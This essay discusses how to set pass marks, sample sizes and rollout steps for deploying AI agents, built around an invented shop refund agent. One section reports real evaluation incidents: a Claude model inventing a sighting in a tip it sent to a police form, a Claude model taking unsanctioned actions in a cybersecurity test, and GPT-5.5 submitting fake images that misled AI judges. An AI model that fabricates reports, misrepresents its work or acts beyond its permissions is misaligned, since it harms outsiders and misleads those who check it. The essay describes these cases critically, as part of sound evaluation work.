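Stronger evidence about the rate is worth more when a wrong decision would cost the shop more, even if the pass mark stays the same. If the true rate is 0.3 percent, the shop loses $1 per request on average. A pilot with 300 requests would lose about $300, but a year with 200,000 requests would lose about $200,000. A $20,000 evaluation wouldn't make sense before the pilot, but it could easily make sense before the full launch.

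The calculation leaves out some reasons for a stricter pass mark. Many people would object to a shop weighing a payment to a stranger's account against savings in staff time, especially because the customer bears part of the cost and the shop keeps the savings. Mistakes also tend to come in groups when every customer deals with the same agent. If the agent misunderstands the returns policy, it could make the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices, whereas a clerk's misunderstanding affects only that clerk's customers.

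But the shop can limit its losses by monitoring the agent closely. If it would discover the problem within a day and could switch the agent off, only a day's requests are at risk, which makes a full launch more like a large pilot. Good monitoring can therefore replace some of the evidence a gate would otherwise require, as long as mistakes show up quickly, rather than months later, and can be corrected.

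Wide use also reveals rare faults. After finding its first three incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, apart from a fourth it had identified shortly before. These figures don't give a failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to reach an outside system. But they illustrate how a serious fault can be absent from almost any sample a developer would think to inspect.

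### Real projects without live deployment

An evaluation can use real tasks and human judges without live customers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this for freelance work, using 240 projects, most of which professionals had already completed through online freelance platforms. The projects include architectural drawings, product designs, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

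An agent receives the written brief and accompanying files and produces the finished work. Trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's by this standard. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

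When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 percent in the summer of 2026. Anyone who set a gate based on the first result would have badly underestimated what agents could do less than a year later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) later announced improvements in areas such as coding, reasoning and vision, so the best score is probably higher by now.

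Part of this rise came from the software around the models. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the summer results by 凤凰网科技, describes a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. A score therefore reflects the model together with its budget and checking procedure, and a company that deployed the same model with less support shouldn't expect the same result.

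The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with AI judges. It calibrated the judges on older models, but they then overestimated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. The AI judges still ranked the agents in roughly the right order.

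This would be good enough for choosing the best of several agents, but a performance gate compares an agent with a fixed threshold. If the threshold had been 15 percent, GPT-5.5 would probably have passed when graded by the AI judges, although people accepted only 6.3 percent of its work. Human grading seems worth its cost here, at least until automated judges improve.

The index has clear gaps as a substitute for deployment. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require contact with other people or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also checked that every brief contained enough information to do the job. The index therefore provides realistic work and realistic marking, but little information about confused customers, delayed consequences or changing conditions, three of the main reasons for wanting evidence from real use.

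The shop could build a small version by running the agent on 300 closed refund requests and having experienced clerks grade its decisions blind. This would test the agent on the shop's own policy and products at no risk to customers. I expect it would catch most common mistakes in a task as narrow as refunds, but it wouldn't show how customers respond to the agent.

### Does the gate require what it forbids?

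The main objection to a real-world gate is that it's circular. An agent needs a record from real use to enter production, but it can't get that record until it's in production. Accenture's scheme has a similar problem at its pilot tier, which requires real-world data before the pilot begins. Taken literally, such a rule would admit only agents that had already been used in violation of it or somewhere with weaker rules.

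The usual reply is that exposure can rise in steps. The refund agent could first replay last year's requests, then work in shadow mode, then propose refunds for a clerk to approve, and then pay small refunds on its own. Each step produces real-world evidence that helps justify the risk of the next. Before each step, the gate requires evidence only from the one before it, which resolves the contradiction.

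I think this reply rebuts the claim that such gates are impossible to pass, but it leaves several problems unsolved. When a customer first reads a message from the agent, the shop has no evidence about how customers react to such messages, because neither replay nor shadow mode provides any. Similarly, when the agent first pays a refund without approval, the shop is relying on evidence from refunds that somebody approved. Each step, however small, introduces something that the earlier record couldn't contain. Small steps make the resulting mistakes less harmful, but the decision to take each one still depends on judgment.

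The most important failures are also often too rare to show up in rollout steps that are small enough to be safe. An agent that pays the wrong person once in 20,000 requests will probably get through a replay, four weeks of shadow mode and a modest pilot without doing so, and then do it several times a year in full use. For such failures, deliberate tests that put the agent in the dangerous situation hundreds of times may give better evidence.

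The steps also favour companies that already have customers. A large retailer can run a shadow trial on its own requests within a week, while a new developer has to persuade a retailer to share its records and staff. Some agents in Accenture's catalogue have no reliability result because too few people have used them. A good agent from an unknown developer could go without a result indefinitely. A scheme could reduce this problem by accepting blind grading of past cases as evidence for starting the first live step, as long as it limited that step to a few cases and had a person check each one.

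### Harm to people outside the evaluation

A live evaluation may put people at risk who never agreed to it, as well as the shop that accepted the risk. On July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It invented a sighting, writing that it might have seen someone matching "the description" near the scene, though the web page contained no description.

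Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among several kinds of unintended behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms in general.

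Nobody noticed the tip for more than two months. Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reported, and told the police on October 7. The police then found it in the site's records. The system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

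Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal. That seems fair for this one, but largely because of a spam filter that had nothing to do with the evaluation. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted the detective's time or drawn suspicion towards an innocent person. Other evaluations have had greater real-world effects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

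The police case also combined synthetic and real-world elements. The website and the consequences were real, but the task was synthetic because no user had asked for a tip. The evaluation therefore put outsiders at risk without providing the main benefit of real use, which is evidence about work that people want done. A saved copy of the page, with a form that didn't send anything, would have shown the same mistake.

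After the incident, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like customers' real use of the models. Simulated websites will have to provide some of the realism, and some failures may appear only after release, when they would again affect outsiders.

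A refund agent is easier to pilot safely than an agent that acts on arbitrary websites, because the shop knows who its customers are. The shop can tell them that an agent is handling their requests, offer them a clerk instead, and have someone read each day's decisions that evening. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop can find the order and pay the customer the next day. An agent that acts on arbitrary websites may affect people its developer cannot identify in advance, so the developer should be able to block an action before it reaches them.

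## How is the pass mark chosen?

The shop that requires 95 percent of refund decisions to be correct could just as easily have asked for 90 or 99. Even for high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires only an "appropriate level of accuracy" and gives no number. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the technical standards now in preparation to leave the choice to providers. They consider the choice partly moral, because whoever sets the mark decides how much harm is tolerable.

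Many pass marks are round numbers, and the Agentic Trust Framework's 95 and 99 percent look like conventions. Microsoft's example targets for agents include fewer than 1 percent failed tasks, more than 95 percent factual accuracy and more than 99 percent successful tool calls. Round numbers are easy to remember and to announce before anyone has seen the results. But using the same number everywhere assumes that mistakes matter about equally in every job. If the shop's clerks get 2 percent of refunds wrong, a 95 percent mark also lets the agent get 5 percent wrong, which is two and a half times as many.

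### Parity with the people who do the work now

The shop could instead require the agent to be about as good as its clerks. Medical researchers make this kind of comparison with a non-inferiority test. They set a margin in advance and check whether the data rule out a new treatment being worse than the old one by more than that margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small comparison often misses a real difference. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) applies the method to AI agents that work out what compiled software does. An agent passes if the data rule out its score being more than one point below that of top human analysts.

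Suppose the clerks are right 98 percent of the time, the shop allows a margin of one percentage point, and the agent scores 97.8 percent. The agent passes if the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to +0.3 points, but fails if it runs from −1.4 to +1.0, because the agent could still be more than a point worse than the clerks.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues used this design to test AI in Swedish breast screening (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). They assigned about 106,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to a process in which AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. The main outcome was the rate of cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed before the next round. The margin allowed this rate to be up to 20 percent higher with AI. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with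 AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported process passed because the upper end of that interval was just below 1.20.

Justifying the margin is the hard part. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) says it should reflect the loss of benefit patients would accept. If no trial of feasible size could rule out a larger loss, the company should say so rather than choose a wider margin that a trial could meet. The company also can't use the drug's expected convenience to justify a wider margin. By the same rule, the shop couldn't allow the agent an extra two points for answering in seconds. It would set the margin on correctness alone, then consider speed in its overall decision.

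These principles leave a lot to judgment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines its clinical margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference. Drug companies called this vague and subjective, but the FDA kept the wording, according to Pink Sheet's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*.

Careless grading is also more dangerous when an agent only has to be shown to be no worse than the clerks, because it makes the test easier to pass. If graders approve almost every decision, the agent and the clerks will both score about 99 percent and the agent will pass. The same grading would make it harder to show that the agent is better than the clerks.

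### The break-even error rate

Parity ignores the money the agent saves. An expected-cost approach includes it, along with the clerks' own mistakes. Let *h* be the clerks' error rate and *p* the agent's, let *c*ₕ and *c*ₐ be what each costs per request, and let *L* be the average loss from an error. A request costs *c*ₕ + *hL* on average with a clerk and *c*ₐ + *pL* with the agent. The two are equal when the agent's error rate is

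*p*\* = *h* + (*c*ₕ − *c*ₐ) ÷ *L*.

Suppose clerks make mistakes in 2 percent of requests and cost $4 per request, the agent costs $0.50 per request, and each mistake costs $200. Then *p*\* is 2% + $3.50 ÷ $200, or 3.75 percent. At that error rate, the agent and the clerks both cost $8 per request, including mistakes. The shop's 95 percent mark would be too lenient, because an agent with 5 percent errors would cost $10.50 per request.

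| Loss per error | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| $20 | 19.5% |
| $200 | 3.75% |
| $1,000 | 2.35% |
| $5,000 | 2.07% |
| $50,000 | 2.007% |

The pass mark approaches the clerks' 2 percent error rate as the loss per mistake grows, because the agent's saving stays at $3.50 per request. That saving covers one extra $200 mistake in every 57 requests, but only one extra $5,000 mistake in about 1,430. When losses are large, the clerks' error rate therefore affects the mark much more than the saving does. At $5,000 per mistake, the saving raises the mark by only 0.07 percentage points. If the shop thinks its clerks' error rate is 2 percent and it is really 1.5 percent, the mark is off by 0.5 points, about seven times as much.

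A shop that doesn't know what a mistake costs can use the formula to find the loss per error at which a tool stops being worthwhile, as Lijo (2026) does in *Counting the Bandages*. In one example, using a tool shortens each task by 18 minutes, but three more defects slip past in every 100 tasks, so the tool is worth using only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. If the refund agent has an error rate of 3 percent, one point above the clerks', the agent is worth using as long as a mistake costs less than $350. The shop may find it easier to judge whether a mistake costs more than $350 than to estimate the exact amount.

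The other inputs are also easy to get wrong. The agent's cost should include the staff time still needed for work such as review, exceptions, rework and upkeep. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) makes this point and warns that an agent's success rate isn't the share of labour it removes. If clerks still spend $1.50 per request checking and correcting the agent, its cost rises to $2 and the pass mark falls to 3 percent.

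The average loss per application depends on how often someone catches an error in time. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives an invented example of a lender whose model fails on 3 percent of applications, with each harmful failure losing $50,000 on average. If 85 percent of failures go through unchecked, the average loss is $1,275 per application. If reviewers stop all but 15 percent, it is $225. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so a pass mark calculated for one level of review doesn't apply to another.

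An agent that can pass difficult cases to a clerk needs a second threshold for individual requests. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) sets it at one minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of a wrong action. If a clerk's review costs $4 and a mistake costs $200, the agent should act only when it is at least 98 percent likely to be right. This assumes that the clerk is never wrong. If clerks are wrong 2 percent of the time, the threshold drops to 96 percent. *READY or Not* (2026) sets a reliability target for the agent and its reviewers together, then looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets it. An agent below the pass mark could then still be useful if the shop pays for enough review.

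### What the formula leaves out

Using one average loss for every mistake hides how much some mistakes cost. Suppose a wrongly refused refund costs $60 and a payment to the wrong person costs $5,000. Clerks make the first mistake in 1.9 percent of requests and the second in 0.1 percent, so their mistakes cost an average of $6.14 per request. One agent wrongly refuses 4 percent of requests and never pays the wrong person, so its mistakes cost $2.40 per request. Another wrongly refuses only 1 percent but pays the wrong person in 0.3 percent, so its mistakes cost $15.60 per request. The second agent makes about a third as many mistakes as the first, but they cost the shop 6.5 times as much.

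Separate marks for each kind of harm would deal with this, but they also show why people might not accept the calculation. *CostNav* (2025) calculates break-even rates for a delivery robot that earns $3.49 per run. If contact with pedestrians were its only cost, the robot would become unprofitable once it caused the mildest class of injury in more than 3.7 percent of runs, the next class in 0.52 percent, or the third in 0.12 percent. Few cities would let a company cause that third class of injury in about one run in 830 just because its deliveries still made a profit.

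The formula also depends on whose losses the shop counts. If a customer gives up on a valid $40 refund, the shop keeps the $40 and might record the mistake as a gain. Including the customer's loss in *L* corrects the calculation, but the customer is still treated unfairly. An average also doesn't distinguish between a refusal that the shop can reverse tomorrow and a payment that it can never recover. Irreversible mistakes should have a stricter limit than their average cost suggests, particularly if one of them could ruin somebody.

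Under an absolute bar, such as the shop's rule that no refund may go to the wrong person, savings can't make up for such cases. The shop has to name the unacceptable failures in advance, and zero incidents in a sample doesn't mean a rate of zero. A zero-incident rule also gets harder to meet as the record grows, so of two equally safe agents, the one with more cases is more likely to fail. Applying the rule to a fixed number of cases would avoid this.

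### Error budgets

Software companies often use a pass mark to control what happens after launch. Google's *Implementing SLOs* describes how its engineers set a service level objective, a target at which almost all users should be happy. The error budget is the gap between that target and 100 percent. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, describes a game service with a target of 99.9 percent. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, it may fail 1,000 of them. Once it exceeds that budget, the team stops all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

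Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification, applies error budgets to AI agents. With a 3.75 percent mark and 10,000 requests a month, the refund agent would have a budget of 375 mistakes. Once the agent had used up that budget, the shop could send all refunds back to clerks for approval. This is more useful than a gate that the agent passes once, but it doesn't tell the shop where to set the mark. It also counts all errors equally. That is reasonable for a game request that a player can repeat, but less so for refunds, where one payment to a stranger may matter more than 100 small delays.

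### Combining several measures

A gate usually has more than one measure, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the individual marks. The strictest rule requires a pass on every measure. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses this rule to decide whether an agent may adopt a change to itself. The change must improve the main result by a meaningful amount and stay within a margin on every protected test, and one failure blocks it however large the improvement. But good agents can fail under this rule through bad luck. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of passing each of ten independent measures, it has only about a 60 percent chance of passing all ten.

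A weighted average avoids this problem but can hide a serious weakness. Suppose four measures count equally and one of them is safety. An agent that scores 100 on the other three and zero on safety averages 75 and beats an agent that scores 70 on everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that reweighting can't fix this weakness. As long as the other measures have some weight, it is always possible to construct two systems where the system with the higher average is worse on the critical measure. An average may therefore be used to rank systems that have already met the safety requirement, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether they meet it.

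The ProofAgent Index is designed to combine the two approaches through its geometric mean and hard blocks. Each of its four scores counts as at least 1, so a single zero doesn't reduce the overall score to zero. The agent with three scores of 100 and one of zero would get about 32, compared with 75 under an ordinary average. A moderate weakness has less effect, so the agent in the earlier example with one score of 40 still gets about 75.5.

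That is between the index's review mark of 65 and its full-readiness mark of 85, so the agent would be "ready with caveats". A hard block would lower its score to 64 and prevent its release. The index is also fail-closed, meaning that if evidence for one of the four scores is missing, the agent is blocked until somebody supplies it. This seems sensible, since a developer could otherwise benefit from not running a test. Although the index is fairly elaborate, its default marks of 65 and 85 are round numbers.

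Bousetouane validated the index on 12 agent configurations in healthcare and finance. Each got a score from 25 test turns and a pass or fail from ten more turns with different traps. A randomly chosen passing configuration outscores a randomly chosen failing one 98 percent of the time, counting ties as half. But two of the eight failing configurations scored above the review mark, and one of them, at 80, tied with a configuration that passed.

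The published scores also don't show that the extra parts of the index help. The cap never changed a result, because all six blocked configurations already scored below 57. In these scores, behaviour alone separates every pass (at least 96) from every failure (about 52 or less), although Bousetouane reports a much weaker result for behaviour alone. All the outcomes came from the index's own test scenarios, not from deployment.

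### Which human service is the comparator?

Both parity and the break-even formula require a human error rate, so the shop has to decide which humans to measure. Its best clerk might be wrong in 0.5 percent of cases, its typical clerk in 2 percent, and a temporary worker in the week after Christmas in 6 percent. The same choice arises with driverless cars, which could be compared with an average driver or a careful one.

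Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the right comparison depends on the system's role. An AI that replaces dermatologists' skin checks should do better than dermatologists, but one that only adds to visits to a general practitioner may not need to be as good. Clinicians seem to think differently. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64 percent wanted AI to outperform the average specialist when it screened for disease, but 80 percent wanted this when it supported a diagnosis that a specialist would still make.

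When deciding whether to deploy an agent, the most relevant comparison is usually with the service that people would get without it. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes public defenders who receive far more video evidence than they have staff to watch. An AI that misses details might do worse than a lawyer who watches every minute, but much of the footage may otherwise go unwatched. In the shop, the alternative to the agent in January might be a clerk's decision that arrives three weeks late. But if the existing service is unacceptably bad, matching it is a poor target.

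Many organisations don't know their human error rate. Even AI researchers, who often compare models with people, frequently lack a good baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images and found no human baseline in 52 of them. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that existing baselines often come from small convenience samples and include no estimate of uncertainty.

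Medicine has better data, but the figures vary with the task and the standard of correctness. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimated error rate of about 5 percent for outpatient diagnosis. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) cites 3 to 6 percent for general X-rays and 10 to 14 percent for knee osteoarthritis, where even experts disagree. A shop that counts only complaints will probably underestimate its clerks' errors, since customers rarely complain about refunds they shouldn't have received. It would do better to mix the clerks' decisions with the agent's and have the same people grade them all without knowing who made each one.

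A pass mark can also be set without a human comparator. Sánchez describes a trial in which an autonomous system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease. It detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease. Both results met FDA targets fixed before the trial, though someone still had to decide that those targets were good enough.

### Strict marks and withheld benefits

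People often hold AI to a higher standard than they hold other people. Lenskjold and colleagues asked 44 staff in a Danish radiology department what error rate they would accept in reading knee X-rays. The average answer was 11.3 percent for humans and 6.8 percent for AI. The department's AI had an error rate of 13 percent in an earlier validation, so it would have failed the staff's standard. The human readers in the research that Lenskjold and colleagues cite would also have failed.

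There are good reasons for some strictness towards AI, though simple prejudice could also play a part. In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish interviewees were much more forgiving of radiologists than of AI. Two of them pointed out that an AI's mistakes would be systematic, whereas one radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day. A stricter mark also helps protect against an evaluation that overstates the agent's performance. Not everyone prefers a human, however. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, patients cared much more about the error rate and about having a second check than about whether a human or an AI made the decision.

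The breast-screening trial shows that an overly strict pass mark can reject a useful system. If Gommers and colleagues had required AI-supported screening to reduce the rate of missed cancers, it would have failed, because the confidence interval included rates up to 18 percent higher than with standard screening. Yet it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so we don't know how much the extra detection helped patients, but the time saved is valuable where radiologists are scarce. Google's reliability engineers also object to requiring perfection, and a talk published under Datadog's name, *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, calls 100 percent the wrong target in most cases.

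Suppose the refund agent's true error rate is 1.5 percent, but the shop rejects it because the pass mark is 1 percent. With 10,000 requests a month and a loss of $200 per mistake, the shop misses out each month on $35,000 in handling savings and $10,000 from 50 mistakes the agent would have avoided. If a lenient mark instead admits an agent with a 5 percent error rate, the shop loses a net $25,000 a month. At $5,000 per mistake, admitting the worse agent would cost nearly $1.5 million a month and rejecting the better one would cost $285,000, so the case for a strict mark is much stronger.

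Admitting a bad agent is also easier to discover than rejecting a good one. The shop has a good chance of noticing a bad agent's extra mistakes and can then withdraw it. If the shop rejects a good agent, the clerks' 50 extra mistakes each month will look normal.

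## How many cases does a pass need?

The shop can only estimate an agent's true error rate from a sample of cases, and luck can move the observed rate in either direction. In *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark of robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on its first attempt in half of 120 trials, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 41.2 to 58.8 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 47.5 percent, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

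Suppose the refund agent gets 96 of 100 decisions right and the pass mark is 95 percent. An agent with a true rate of only about 91 percent would score at least 96 one time in 20, so 91 percent is the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound. The agent passes, but the shop can't rule out, at that level of confidence, that it gets almost 9 percent of refunds wrong.

Bad agents therefore pass small tests fairly often. An agent that is right 93 percent of the time has a 29 percent chance of getting at least 95 of 100 cases right. If the rule requires more than 95 percent, as the Agentic Trust Framework does, the agent needs 96 and its chance falls to 16 percent. At $0.50 per request and $200 per mistake, this agent would cost the shop $14.50 per request, compared with $8 for the clerks.

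### Holding the bound to the pass mark

The shop can instead require the lower bound to reach 95 percent. An agent that is right exactly 95 percent of the time gets *n* cases in a row right with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 59, so 59 cases without a mistake show at least 95 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. If the shop allows one mistake, it needs 93 cases.

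| Mistakes allowed | Cases needed to show 95% | Cases needed to show 99% | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 98% passes the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 63% |
| 4 | 181 | 913 | 70% |
| 9 | 311 | 1,568 | 90% |

Every test for 95 percent in this table gives an agent below that level at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The tests differ in how often they reject a good agent. An agent that matches the clerks' 98 percent would fail the 59-case test 70 percent of the time, but the 311-case test only 10 percent of the time. The larger test is therefore the better choice for a shop that wants to avoid rejecting good agents, though both protect equally well against bad ones.

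A scheme can also reduce the number of cases by accepting lower confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies software that learns by trial and error, uses 90 percent confidence. To show an error rate below 5 percent, it needs 45 cases with no failures, 77 with one failure or 105 with two. The drawback is that an agent with an error rate of exactly 5 percent now has a 10 percent chance of passing.

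### What a clean record rules out

Schemes often require zero critical incidents, so it helps to have a quick way of reading a record with no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the rate at which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and suggested using it for more than 30 patients. It also works tolerably well for smaller samples. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, the rule gives 15 percent after 20 clean trials, where the exact bound is 13.9 percent,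 and 6 percent after 50, where the exact bound is 5.8 percent.

An agent that takes 500 actions a day would complete 28,000 in the eight weeks that the Agentic Trust Framework requires before promotion to Principal. Even if none of those actions caused an incident, the true incident rate could still be 3 in 28,000, or about 1 in 9,300. At 500 actions a day, that rate would mean one incident about every 19 days. If the company then used the agent for 50,000 actions a day, it would mean about five incidents a day, even if the new cases were exactly like the old ones.

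The framework sets no minimum number of cases, which matters here too. If the agent handled only 30 refund requests in those eight weeks, all without a critical incident, its true rate of critical incidents could still be almost one in ten.

The most likely rate after a clean record is much lower than the upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using 95 percent upper bounds out of caution in later calculations can backfire. Suppose clerks cause a critical incident in one request in 5,000, and the agent has handled 10,000 requests without one. The agent's upper bound is about 3 in 10,000, higher than the clerks' 2 in 10,000. If the shop treated this bound as the agent's actual rate, it would keep the clerks, although the agent is probably safer.

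### Cases that fail together

All these calculations treat cases as independent, but real cases often share a user, a product or a fault. If one customer's writing confuses the refund agent, the agent will probably misread that customer's next message too, so the second message adds less information than one from a new customer.

A standard correction from survey research, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work in 1965, converts the sample into an equivalent number of independent cases:

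effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *n* is the number of cases, *m* is the number from each user, and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between users. Every case counts in full if *ρ* is 0, and each user counts as a single case if it is 1. With 1,000 cases from 50 users and *ρ* = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 1,000 cases count as about 345 independent cases.

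More cases from the same people help less and less. If those 50 users sent 20,000 requests instead, the effective sample would be 489, and no number of further requests from them could raise it above 500. The shop would learn more from 500 users with two requests each, which would give an effective sample of about 909.

Developers often run each test task several times, and these repeats are also correlated. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. The intraclass correlation between runs of the same question ranged from about 0.30 to 0.77. At a correlation of 0.5, replaying 100 past refund requests ten times each would give the shop 1,000 results but an effective sample size of about 182.

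Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend using a fixed number of runs to test more tasks rather than to repeat each task more often. In an example where differences between tasks cause five times as much variance as differences between runs, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68 percent lower than ten tasks run 40 times each. But one of their formulas for a confidence interval divides by the total number of runs, as if all the runs were independent, so using it would usually overstate the certainty of the result.

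The correction can be large. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that allowed for repeated items were more than three times the usual ones. A standard error three times as large means the effective sample is a ninth of its apparent size. The LEAF interval for GPT-6 Astra might also be too narrow, because the 120 trials were three versions each of 40 tasks. If the correlation within a task were 0.5, they would be equivalent to 60 independent trials, and the interval would run from about 38 to 62 percent.

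Grading has the same problem. If a shop asks an AI judge to rate each refund decision ten times, the errors may not average out, because a judge that misunderstands the returns policy will usually misunderstand it all ten times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

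Correcting by user still doesn't account for faults that affect everyone at once. An agent's cases all share the same model, the same instructions and usually the same payment service. Suppose critical incidents happen only on days when an outside service sends bad data, and dozens of refunds go wrong together on those days. The eight-week record then contains 56 independent days, not 28,000 independent actions, and even with a clean record, the true rate could be about one bad day in 19. At 50,000 actions a day, a single bad day could do great harm. To learn about such faults, the shop needs to observe more days, because more requests per day would add almost no information.

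### Checking the results every evening

The sample sizes in the table also hold only if the shop chooses one row in advance. If the shop instead checks after 59 cases and, each time the agent fails, extends the test to 93, 124, 153 and finally 181 cases, an agent that is wrong exactly 5 percent of the time has about a 12 percent chance of passing at some point, compared with about 5 percent for any single row. A developer who resubmits an agent until it passes similarly raises the chance that it passes by luck.

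More frequent checks make this worse. In a simulation in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), a test with a nominal false positive rate of 10 percent, run after every new observation, had a 70 percent chance of a false positive by the 500th. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the chance can reach 100 percent if sampling continues indefinitely. A shop that checks every evening and promotes on the first good result could eventually promote an agent right at the limit.

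The simplest solution is to fix the number of cases and decide once, but then the shop has to keep collecting data even when the answer is already fairly clear. A sequential test allows repeated checks. Abraham Wald's classical version fixes a stopping rule in advance and limits the chance of each kind of wrong decision. Newer "anytime-valid" methods let the tester stop at any point, even an unplanned one, according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024).

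One such test for the refund agent works like a series of bets against the claim that the agent is wrong at least 5 percent of the time. The shop starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, after each correct decision, and by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, after each mistake. If the true error rate is 5 percent, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.02/0.05) = 1,

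so the score has no tendency to grow on average. It then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the shop looks. At higher error rates the average multiplier is below 1. The shop can therefore promote the agent as soon as the score reaches 20.

A perfect record reaches 20 after 97 cases instead of 59, and each mistake takes about 30 further correct decisions to offset. The extra cases are needed because the shop can check the results every evening, stopping early if the agent does well or giving up if it does badly. Physical AI describes a sequential test for comparing robot control programs that needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than another method with equal accuracy.

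Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid throughout data collection, so that an evaluator can stop once an estimate is precise enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) also lets the auditor choose the next cases based on earlier results. A shop that notices mistakes on damaged goods could use this to examine more of those cases, although an ordinary average over those extra cases would no longer describe the typical request.

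### Getting the same request right every time

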